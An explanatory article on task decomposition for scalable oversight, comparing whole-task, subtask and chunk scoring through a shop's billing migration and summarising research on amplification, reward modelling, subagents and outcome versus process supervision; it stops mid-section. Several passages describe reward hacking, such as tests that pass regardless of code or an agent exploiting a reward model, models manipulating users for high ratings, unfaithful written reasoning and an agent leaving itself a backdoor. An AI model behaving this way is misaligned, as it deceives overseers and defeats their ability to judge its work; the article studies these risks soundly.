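# Task decomposition for scalable oversight: scoring work whole, by subtask or in chunks

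## Three ways to score a long piece of work

Task decomposition means dividing a large job into smaller ones. It can help people oversee AI systems, because a person who cannot judge a long piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge its parts. *Task Decomposition*, a textbook page from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the example of someone who has no time to read a book but can check the summary of one chapter. Anyone who relies on the method has to decide how large the parts should be and whether to score them separately or score only the finished job.

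The *overseer* is the person, organisation or AI system that scores the work and sets the reward. The *worker* is the human or AI system that does the work and responds to the scores. The worker has been through every step, while the overseer sees the result, perhaps with a log of how it was produced, and has an hour or an afternoon to review it. Redoing the job to check it would defeat the purpose of handing it over. So the overseer looks at some of the work, grouped in some way, and decides from that whether to use the work and what reward to give the worker.

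People now give AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) jobs long enough for this to matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which describes how the company's own researchers use such agents, reports that the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks the researchers chose to delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam adjusts OpenAI's data and calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. On either estimate, an overseer who hands over a day's work should expect faults in it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI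 agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that even work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

### A shop moves its billing system

Suppose a shop owner (the overseer) asks an AI agent (the worker) to move the shop's billing system to a new database. The job has six *subtasks*, which are units of work within the larger job, each with a definite end point.

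| | Subtask | An example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design the tables | There is nowhere to record a partial refund |
| 2 | Write the migration script | The script skips customers who have two addresses |
| 3 | Convert the old records | Some old invoices arrive with the wrong date |
| 4 | Adapt the payment code | Some card payments go through twice |
| 5 | Write the tests | The tests pass whatever the payment code does |
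| 6 | Write the rollback procedure (the steps for going back to the old system) | Going back loses every sale made since the switch |

Each of the six subtasks is sound with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the migration is sound only if all six are. The probability of a sound migration is therefore 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Exactly one subtask is faulty in about 35% of migrations, and two or more are faulty in about 11%. Independence is a simplification, because a bad table design would probably lead to a bad migration script.

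In *whole-task scoring*, the owner gives the finished migration one score. In *subtask scoring*, she scores each of the six subtasks separately. In *chunk scoring*, she groups consecutive subtasks and gives each group, or *chunk*, one score. For example, subtasks 1 to 3, which concern the data, might form one chunk, and subtasks 4 to 6, which concern the running system, another. A chunk of three is sound with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. The three methods differ only in chunk size, since whole-task scoring uses one chunk of six subtasks and subtask scoring uses six chunks of one.

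Collecting more scores often takes more effort, because the owner has to read the work closely for each one. But a whole-task score can also take a lot of effort, if the only reliable way to get it is to run the new system for a month and compare every bill. Even then she would miss a bad rollback procedure, which does no harm until somebody needs it.

The list of six is also only one *decomposition*, or *split*, of the job. Another engineer might have divided it by type of customer, moving and testing the wholesale accounts before the rest.

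### Informing the overseer and rewarding the worker

A score has two uses. The overseer uses it to make decisions, such as whether to switch the new system on or which part to send back. It also determines the worker's reward, which may be a fee if the worker is a human contractor. For an AI system in training, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to make similar behaviour more or less likely in future. A scoring scheme can be good for one use and bad for the other.

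Suppose the owner uses whole-task scoring, her score is accurate, and the migration fails. The scheme has the advantage of rewarding the outcome she wants, so five good subtasks and one bad one earn no reward. But the score gives her little information. Before seeing it, she gave each subtask a 10% chance of being faulty. Now she should give each one about 21% (0.1 divided by 0.47, the chance that at least one of the six is faulty). Because the figure is the same for all six, she still doesn't know where to look for the fault.

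*Credit assignment* means working out which parts of the work caused a good or bad result. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, say that an advantage of training on judged outcomes is that the user doesn't have to do this. The user rates the outcome, and the learning algorithm works out which actions to repeat. This advantage applies in training, where a system can make many attempts, but it doesn't help the shop owner, who has one migration and wants to know what to repair.

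A score can also stop being informative once a system is rewarded for raising it. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, a program that learns from human feedback to score an agent's play, then froze it and trained a new agent on its scores. Those scores rose during training while the agent's true score in the game plummeted, because the agent had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how the same thing could happen outside games. They write that users' reported satisfaction may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society, but a system that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops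 being a good one when it becomes a target.

In the billing job, the share of tests that pass is a reasonable sign of quality as long as no reward depends on it. An owner who pays by that share may well get tests that cannot fail. This would be *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the overseer did not intend and would not approve of. Scoring the parts creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because there are more scores and each is further from what the overseer cares about.

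In AI training, scoring the whole is called *outcome supervision*, which means training a system on a score for its final result. Scoring the parts is called *process supervision*, which means training it on scores for its intermediate steps. If a model solves an algebra problem in ten lines, it gets one mark for the answer under outcome supervision and ten marks under process supervision. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on AI safety in Paris, presents the case for process supervision, which is that training on end results alone can leave a system's reasoning opaque. But the summary also warns that the reasoning a language model writes out can misrepresent the real basis of its answer, in which case the overseer is scoring an inaccurate account of how the model reached it. Researchers have compared the two kinds of training on mathematics problems, and the results depend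 on what they measured.

### What the worker may know

The worker's advantage over the overseer has three components, and they call for different remedies. (To say that an AI agent "knows" something is to say only that it has the information and that the information can affect what it does.)

The worker may know how carefully it worked. After converting the old records, the agent may have compared all of them with the originals or only twenty, and the owner gets the same kind of file either way. Economists call this hidden action, and they usually address it by tying the reward to something that care makes more likely.

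Whether the result is right is a separate question from how carefully the agent worked. A careful conversion can fail because the old system stored its dates in a format nobody would have guessed, while a careless one can succeed if the data held no surprises. The agent may know as little as the overseer about whether the result is right. If it has noticed that the payment code sometimes charges twice, the owner could in principle learn this by rewarding honest reports. If it hasn't noticed, she has to test the code. Many jobs also have no agreed right answer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that AI benchmarks mostly use self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify, whereas people in ordinary workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

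The worker may also know which subtasks depend on each other. After working through the code, the agent may have found that the migration script, the old records and the payment code all use the same rule for rounding prices, so those three subtasks succeed or fail together. The owner sees a list of six subtasks and assumes they are six separate risks. She could score all six correctly and still misjudge how much she had learned. An agent that divides the job itself can also choose a split that favors it.

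### How decomposition entered AI oversight

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let an overseer judge work too long or too difficult to check directly. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, which is too technical for most people; corporate networks, which are too complex; and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects come too late. Their proposal assumes that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. They concede that this fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which may be as hard to judge as to find, but they think an explanation alongside the answer restores the advantage. One way to test such methods is "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise an AI system that is better than they are at some task, and experts then check how well they did. *AGISF Week 4* describes a 2022 sandwiching experiment with multiple-choice questions.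 The non-experts generally succeeded, but they were also highly confident in some false answers and so did not know that those answers needed more checking.

Two proposals in 2018 introduced decomposition to scalable oversight. The first was iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues. It was meant for tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or judge. A person breaks a hard question into easier subquestions, puts them one at a time to the current version of an AI model, and combines the answers into an answer to the original question. The model then trains to give that combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Nobody scores the final answers against an outside standard,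 so the only standard lies in how the person splits the questions and combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the proposal on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of expert examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the "expert" was a hand-coded algorithm that could always split the problem, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting tasks in the real world.

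Leike and colleagues made the second proposal, recursive reward modelling, a month later. It splits up the judging. Suppose a user wants to train an AI system to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every score would be slow and expensive, so AI assistants help the user score it by summarising the plot, checking the spelling, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. The assistants have learned these easier tasks from user feedback in the same way. The researchers compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow as one level of training builds on another.

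They also say that any scheme that scores parts separately must cover every aspect of the result, because training may push an unassessed aspect in any direction. A shop owner leaves such a gap if she scores her six subtasks but never asks who can now read the customers' card details. As one remedy, Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose the split and another look for what it omits.

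In this scheme, the parts of the novel are aspects of the finished text, while the parts of the billing job are stages of work. An overseer can split a job either way, but the part scores must be reliable evidence about the whole. A job's *decomposability* is how far it allows this. An early large-scale attempt, OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books, had mixed results. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the entire book, and people judged the result using the chapter summaries instead of reading the book. Most of the summaries were good, according to *AGISF Week 4*, but the method could miss the book's high-level plot.

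## Checking whether the job splits into parts that can be judged

Before the shop owner pays for part scores, she needs to know whether good parts will make a good migration. She can test a proposed split against five conditions.

| Condition | In the billing job |
|---|---|
| Each part has a clear end point | Converting the old records ends when every record is in the new database. "Make the system reliable" would have no end. |
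| The overseer can judge the part with little outside context | She can lay an old invoice next to its converted copy. To judge the table design, she has to know what the shop will want to record in later years. |
| The part is easier to judge than the whole | She can rehearse the rollback on a copy in an afternoon. Checking the whole migration takes a month of bills. |
| The parts interact little | The payment code reads what the migration script wrote, so a choice in one can break the other. |
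| Sound parts together make a sound whole | This fails if two parts clash, or if the list omits something, such as who can read the customers' card details. |

The owner can check each subtask's end point, context and ease of judging by reading the list. Interactions between subtasks are harder to see, and even rare clashes can cause many failures. Six subtasks make 15 pairs. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of clashing even when both subtasks are sound, the chance that no pair clashes is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. About one migration in seven would then fail even though the owner had correctly given all six subtasks full marks.

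### One subtask that passes and two that clash

Subtask 5, writing the tests, passes this check. It ends when every kind of payment the shop accepts has a test. To judge the tests, the owner deliberately breaks a copy of the payment code, say by making it charge each card twice, and runs them. If they still pass, they are bad. The owner can do this in minutes without knowing anything about the database. Nothing else in the migration uses the tests, so a fault in them can't cause faults elsewhere, though it may hide them.

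The migration script and the payment code can fail together even though each is correct on its own. Suppose the script stores dates with the day first, as the old system did, so that 3 April becomes 03/04. The payment code reads the month first, so it takes this as 4 March. The script passes inspection because every date matches the original. The payment code passes because the agent tested it on sample invoices that had the month first. After the switch, any date after the 12th of a month causes an error, because there is no thirteenth month, and somebody notices. But for 132 days of the year, the code reads a valid but wrong date and charges the customer on the wrong day.

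Subtask scoring gives both pieces full marks. Scoring two chunks of three doesn't help either, because the script is in one chunk and the payment code in the other. The owner needs to add a written rule for dates to her list, with a check that sends a few invoices through both the script and the payment code.

### Dividing until each part can be verified

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule for how far to divide a job. Under "contract-first decomposition", the delegator hands over a piece of work only when there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If a piece is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing it until each part can be checked by an available method, such as automated tests or formal proofs. The shop owner might find "adapt the payment code" too broad and replace it with charging a card, refunding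 a card and retrying a declined card, each with its own test.

For short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, specifying and verifying the work can take more effort than the work is worth, and the delegator does better to skip the procedure. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter safeguards for irreversible steps, such as deleting a database. So the owner might list "delete the old database" separately, even though it takes a single command.

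This is a proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind, with no experiments to support it. It deals well with end points and ease of judging, but it can make interaction worse because every split creates a new boundary. Twelve subtasks make 66 pairs. If the risk of conflict per pair stayed at 1%, twelve sound subtasks would give a sound migration only about half the time. This estimate is pessimistic, since smaller parts have fewer ways to conflict. Division also does little to help with judging matters of taste. The proposal's example is designing a compelling logo, which typically needs a person to give feedback over several rounds.

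### Whether a split makes the work easier to judge

A tidy list of subtasks doesn't always help a person find the fault. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much different splits helped. Thirty programmers spent 177 hours repairing programs that GPT-4 had written for contest problems. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medalists. The other 19 could solve medium problems on a practice site but seldom the hard ones. Some received GPT-4's original program, and others received a version that a model had divided into separate functions, one for each subtask. The researchers checked that the divided version gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so that a split could not help just by removing the bugs.

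Their measure of a helpful split, *assistive value*, adds up the quality of the program over the time a person spends repairing it:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a faulty program passes 40% of its tests and the programmer has 60 minutes to fix it. If one split lets her fix it after 40 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36. If another lets her fix it after 10 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. The measure gives the faster repair a higher value, even though both succeed.

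To produce better splits, the researchers had people repair differently divided versions of the same program and say what had helped or hindered them. They gave a language model five contrasting pairs as examples. The model then criticised a first attempt at a split, revised it, and chose among the revisions. With the resulting splits, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, up from 30.0%, and experts repaired 90%, up from 56.7%. The paper's "33.3% more problems" refers to percentage points; the number of programs non-experts repaired more than doubled. Non-experts also reached a 68% pass rate in 12 minutes instead of 40. The splits helped little with programs that people could already repair in under 25 minutes.

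When people had to pick the more helpful of two splits without trying a repair, they were right 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples of past repairs. The shop owner therefore has reason not to trust her first impression of a list. She could test it by planting a known fault in a copy of the system and timing how long someone takes to find it.

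One useful split put the code for opening or closing a single door into its own function. A reader could then see at once that the program treated each door independently, although the doors in the problem affected one another.

The results support splitting as an aid for a person who still works on the whole program. Nobody scored the functions separately, and a repair counted as successful if the complete program passed automated tests. Wen and colleagues did not try programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook, or splits designed to mislead. Splitting also helped AI overseers, but GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to only 42.9% on one set of problems.

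### What the parts leave out

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI model summarized short passages of a book and then summarized those summaries, losing context from one level to the next. A fixed algorithm split the book, and each summary one level up from the passages typically covered ten to thirteen of them. Some passages made no sense on their own, so the researchers also gave the model as many of its earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. Giving it the book's earlier text instead worked worse, because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once.

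People supervised one summary at a time. They saw the same input as the model, and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two. A reward model learned from these choices, and the summariser trained on the reward model's scores. The reward for one summary did not pass to any other summary in the tree. The summariser was therefore not penalised for leaving a detail out of chapter 2's summary that was needed in chapter 30, unless the person judging chapter 2 happened to see that the detail mattered.

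Having someone read the entire book for each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much as this method. But the finished summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context, and they matched human-written ones for only about 5% of books. On Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary begins with his school years in Hawaii and follows his marriage and his entry into politics. The best summary from the fully trained model opens with his winning the presidency. Another model, which had learned only from human-written examples, was probably summarizing some passage fairly when it introduced someone called Laura, reported that she had breast cancer, and moved on to Middle East policy.

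Wu and colleagues generally found that more training on the passages led to better-rated summaries one level up, though they did not study this systematically. A reader can also use the tree to trace an odd sentence back to the passage it came from, which helps with repairs.

A split can also lose the question altogether. In an experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini broke hard questions into about nine subtasks each and answered them. People recruited online answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the model assembled a final answer from both. Compared with people answering the whole question unaided, accuracy changed as follows:

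| Type of question | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Factual questions that need a search (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Spotting deception (three datasets) | 0 on each |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

The deception questions failed because the model based its subtasks on the topic of the conversation. If a conversation contained gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening. None of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so getting them all right did not answer the original question. The owner's list of six has a similar gap, since no item covers whether the agent has left itself a way into the system.

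The individual numbers may be unreliable. The experiment used 191 questions from eight datasets, but only 122 were in the test set, so a large difference may come from a handful of questions. On QuALITY, the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks, so human judgement probably explains little of the gain there. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's answers. On a full test set of 952 questions, most of which the AI answered alone, adding the subtask method raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.2%.

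It is still an open question whether subtasks that are each done well combine into a good whole. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a project page linked to a 2025 workshop paper, calls this part-to-whole generalisation. The project plans to train a model to split tasks into subtasks simple enough for a weaker model, and to reward the splitting model when the recombined answer is correct. This training needs final answers that somebody can check, which are scarce in the jobs where an overseer most needs help.

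### Measuring how much the parts interact

An AI agent can hand parts of its job to separate instances called *subagents*. Like an overseer who looks at one part, a subagent lacks the context of the rest. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, studied when this division helps, and their way of measuring interaction is also useful to an overseer.

One method represents each step of a job as a point in a diagram. A link joins an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action markedly worse. A *bridge edge* is a link whose removal splits the diagram into two unconnected pieces. Bridges are good places to split the job because only one link connects the two parts.

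The same idea roughly applies to the six billing subtasks. The table design affects both the script and the payment code. The script produces the converted records, and the payment code reads them. These four links form a loop. If the owner cuts any one of them, the other three still connect the subtasks, so none of the four is a bridge. The link from the payment code to the tests is a bridge, because nothing else connects the tests to the rest of the job.

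Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods that use subagents, and with their own method, which creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. These are the scores, in percent, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Existing subagent methods | Subagents at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
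| Writing a whole code library (NL2Repo) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports (Deep Research Bench II) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks (AgentIF-OneDay) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods did worse than a single agent on both programming benchmarks and mostly did better on the other two. Results with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were much the same. The researchers think this is because programming jobs have fewer bridges. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, which suggests they split into three or four pieces. Scores on those tasks peaked with a limit of four agents and fell when the limit was higher.

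One failure closely resembles the clash over dates. The job was to build the game Doom to run on a supplied virtual machine (a simulated computer). The split left out the build settings' dependence on the machine's memory layout. One agent kept adjusting settings that were not the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing, and neither had the information to break the cycle.

Cutting in the wrong place also seems to do more harm than missing a good place to cut. Across the everyday tasks, a method's score relative to the computing it used depended more on whether its cuts fell at real bridges than on how many bridges it found. An overseer who isn't sure whether two subtasks are separate should probably keep them together. She will often be unsure, because the true bridges only become clear once the job is over. Applying any of this to scoring is an inference, since the study measured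 how well agents did the work and nobody scored the parts.

### When the job does not split

A billing migration is a programming job with several loops in it, so the owner should expect trouble scoring her six subtasks separately. Before she gives up on scoring parts, she can try splitting the job differently. For example, the agent could move the wholesale accounts first, perhaps thirty customers. That part would include some of the work on the tables, the script, the converted records and the payment code, so a clash over dates would show up in the first invoices. The drawback is that she would have to run two billing systems side by side for a while. If every split she can think of separates subtasks that are in the same loop, she can score those subtasks together, or run the whole migration on a copy and score that.

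This is also hard for some jobs because no single person knows enough to judge the whole. *Partitioned human supervision* keeps the job in one piece and divides the judging among experts in different fields. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such answers.

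Suppose an AI system diagnoses faults in many shops' migrations, each time naming one of four components: the tables, the script, the records or the payment code. For every fault, the overseer picks one component at random and asks the engineer responsible for it only whether the fault is there. A yes gives her the right answer, and a no rules one answer out.

Take the faults where the engineer said no. If the AI system's diagnosis is right, it never names the component that the engineer ruled out. If it is wrong, it has named one of three wrong components, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is a third. With K options, and with q as the share of cases in which the system avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy A is

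A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If the system avoids the ruled-out component in 90% of cases, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, so treating the 90% as its accuracy would overstate its performance.

A ruled-out answer carries less information than a full answer, so the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A of them to match the precision of one full answer. That is about four in this example, but 71 if there are 16 options (K = 16) and the system is right 20% of the time (A = 0.2).

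Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing benchmarks. On medical exam questions, with 300 ruled-out answers per run, the average estimate was 92.67%, against 92.66% from the complete set of correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the average was also close (77.0% against 78.0%), but the three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Combining full and ruled-out answers reduced that to 1.6. The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automated search for agent designs. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers reported the better of two versions of the signal.

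No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the ruled-out answers from known correct ones, so the results don't show how well the method works when experts are mistaken or unsure, or when their fields overlap.

They suggest debugging as a use, with each engineer confirming that a fault is not in their component. The clash over dates would defeat this, because all four engineers, including those for the script and the payment code, could truthfully say that their component does what its specification requires. The formula assumes that exactly one of the four options is right, so it doesn't cover a fault that lies between components. Somebody would still have to send an invoice through the whole system.

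## What scores on the parts tell the overseer

If each of the six billing subtasks is sound 90% of the time, the whole migration is sound with probability 0.53. If a check of the whole task fails, the owner knows only that each subtask has a 0.21 probability of being faulty. Checking the six subtasks separately would narrow this down, but it takes more of her time, and how much she learns from each verdict depends on how often the agent's work is faulty.

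### Measuring the information in a verdict

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much more likely, the owner could have guessed it, so on average she learns less from hearing it. For a verdict that is positive with probability p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The whole task is about as likely to pass as to fail, so its verdict carries about 1 bit of information. A verdict on one subtask carries about half as much, 0.47 bits, because the owner expects a pass and usually gets one. The six subtask verdicts together carry 2.8 bits, nearly three times as much as the whole-task verdict.

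The balance shifts with the quality of the work:

| Chance that each subtask is sound | Chance that the migration is sound | Bits in the whole-task verdict | Bits in one subtask verdict | Bits in all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 1 | 6 |

If the agent is very reliable, the whole-task verdict gives the owner two thirds of the information she could get from verdicts on all six subtasks, but it gives her almost none if each subtask is sound only half the time. In that case only one migration in 64 succeeds, so she already expects a failure, and seeing one raises the chance that any given subtask is faulty from 50% to just 50.8%. An AI system learning a hard task is often in this position, since nearly all its attempts fail and the failures look alike.

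These figures assume independent subtasks. If the migration script, the old records and the payment code always succeed or fail together, the owner still pays for six verdicts but gets only as much information as four would give, 1.9 bits instead of 2.8. Bits also measure how unpredictable a verdict is, not how much it matters, so a bad rollback procedure counts the same as payment code that charges cards twice.

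### Allowing for the owner's own mistakes

If the owner gets 5% of her verdicts wrong, a set of six contains at least one mistake 26% of the time, so she will report a nonexistent fault in about a quarter of sound migrations. When she marks a subtask as faulty, there is a 68% chance that it is, so about one repair in three is unnecessary. The same error rate reduces the information in six verdicts from 2.8 bits to 1.8, and in a whole-task verdict from 1 bit to 0.7.

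The owner can trust passing verdicts more. If all six subtasks pass, the migration is sound with probability 0.97, compared with 0.96 for a whole-task pass with the same error rate. The two are about equally good for deciding whether to switch on the new system, and the subtask verdicts are more useful only when she has something to repair.

Clashes between subtasks change this comparison. With the 1% risk of a clash per pair assumed earlier, a migration that passes all six subtask checks is sound with probability only 0.83, because nobody has checked the pairs. One that passes the whole-task check is still sound with probability 0.94, assuming her check would reveal a clash. That is likely if she runs the system for a month and less likely if she only reads the code.

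### Recovering step scores from totals

So far the owner has had only one migration to judge. In training, an AI system makes thousands of attempts, and comparing their total scores can reveal information that no single total provides.

Imagine a contractor who has moved many shops to new billing systems. For each shop she either wrote a new migration script or adapted an old one, and either rewrote the payment code or patched it. Every shop gave her one score for the whole job, and the averages were:

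| | Payment code rewritten | Payment code patched |
|---|---|---|
| New script | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Adapted script | 0.5 | never tried |

If the total is a script score plus a payment code score, then rewriting the code adds 0.3 and writing a new script adds 0.2. The combination she never tried should score 0.2. She now knows the better choice at each step, even though nobody scored the script or the payment code separately. She can't tell how many of the 0.7 points come from the script, because adding 0.1 to every script score and subtracting 0.1 from every payment code score leaves the totals unchanged. This shift doesn't affect which choice is better at each step.

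Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a general method. Real totals are noisier than the contractor's averages, so they use regression. Out of a set of candidate functions r for scoring steps, they choose the one whose sums come closest to the recorded totals R:

minimise Σ (r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step H) − R)²,

where H is the number of steps and the outer sum runs over the recorded attempts. They fit r on half the records and use it to fill in the missing step scores in the other half. Any learning algorithm that needs step scores can then train on the result.

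Their theorem limits how far wrong this can go. Take any way of doing the job, including one that differs from the recorded attempts. With n recorded attempts, the error in its predicted average total is, up to a constant factor, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n).

M is the number of candidate functions, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the records cover the new way of working. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new way takes a step in a given situation to how often the recorded attempts took it. If the contractor rewrote the payment code for one shop in ten and now plans to rewrite it for every shop, C is at least 10, and she needs at least ten times as many records as she would if C were 1.

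To keep the error the same, the number of records, n, must also grow with the cube of the number of steps, H, so doubling the steps requires eight times as many records. Outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps in the sense that the extra data required grows as a fixed power of H rather than doubling with every added step.

C concerns single steps, which is surprising because researchers had generally expected that learning from totals would require records of whole sequences. If a new way of working is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each of six steps, and the choices don't affect each other, the ratio is 2 for each step but 2⁶, or 64, for the whole sequence. With 20 steps, the sequence ratio would exceed a million.

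The theorem was hard to prove because errors can cancel. A scoring function might score the script 0.1 too high and the payment code 0.1 too low, and the total would still be right. But the recorded attempts reach the same situation by many routes and leave it by many others. If the error accumulated before that situation varied by route, the later errors could not cancel it in every attempt, and some totals would be wrong. So if the totals fit well, the error on each side of a commonly visited situation must be nearly constant, and a constant error does little harm.

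Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes. This conclusion requires that the total be a sum of step scores and that the candidate functions include the true one. A pass-or-fail verdict on a migration is not naturally a sum. Assigning the entire score to the last step makes it one, but then the description of the situation at that step must include every earlier fault.

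A related problem arises with language models. If each word fragment is a step and the situation is all the text so far, the final situation contains the whole sequence. Covering every step then means covering every sequence, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when discussing training on preferences, and C can be as large as the researchers originally feared. The favourable version of the theorem applies better to jobs where many routes lead to the same situation, such as building a database that ends up with the same tables whoever designed them.

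### When the learner has to explore

Jia and colleagues assume that the attempts are already recorded. A system that learns by trial and error must choose its own attempts and sees scores only for those. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step problem in which such a learner can find a good solution quickly from step scores but needs an exponential number of attempts if it sees only total scores.

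The learner has to guess a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. It picks one direction from a long list. Let x be the similarity between its guess and the hidden direction, with 1 for a perfect match, 0 for directions at right angles, and negative values for directions that point away. The list is spread out so that no wrong guess has a similarity above 2/3. The score for step 1 rises with x, and the score for step 2 falls by the same amount:

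step 1: (1 + x + max(x − 2/3, 0)) / 3

step 2: (1 − x) / 3

The two scores add up as follows:

| Similarity of the guess (x) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

Every wrong guess has the same average total, so a learner that sees only totals can't tell whether it is getting closer. It has to work through the list, which can contain about 640 million directions when there are 100 dimensions. A learner that sees the score for step 2 can work out x for each guess and combine the results from different guesses to calculate the hidden direction. The number of attempts this takes grows roughly with d². The exponential growth in attempts when using totals comes from the number of dimensions, since the job has only two steps.

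This doesn't contradict the theorem about recorded attempts. To use that theorem here, the records would have to include every direction reasonably often. With 640 million directions, at least one makes up no more than one in 640 million of the records. C is therefore at least 640 million, and the guarantee requires an enormous number of records.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a learner that explores can find a good solution from totals alone if some mix of attempts can cover every relevant situation reasonably well. The number of attempts it needs grows with the cube of the number of steps. Both results therefore depend on coverage. Step scores gave an exponential advantage in the direction problem because the learner didn't need coverage and could infer the scores of directions it had never tried from the scores of a few guesses.

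Exploration does create one problem that recorded attempts avoid. The obvious approach is to fit step scores to the totals so far, act on them, and repeat. Chen and colleagues show that the learner can get stuck. Put in terms of the billing job, their counterexample has two explanations of how the work earns its score:

| | Script | Payment code rewritten | Payment code patched |
|---|---|---|---|
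| True scores | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mistaken scores | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Under both explanations, a migration with patched payment code earns 0.39. A learner that starts with the mistaken scores rates patching highest, so it always patches and never gets evidence against those scores. It therefore never tries rewriting, which would earn 0.40. The loss is small, but further attempts don't reduce it. The remedy is to fit the step scores and the expected totals together and, when two explanations fit equally well, to act on the one that predicts the higher total. Here that total is 0.40, so the learner tries rewriting.

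### Grade-school problems in 2022

The theory sets limits on what an ideal algorithm could learn. Researchers first studied actual training in mathematics, where they could check final answers automatically and ask people to judge the steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. The researchers, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. In the most outcome-based version, the model produced many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. In a more process-based version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

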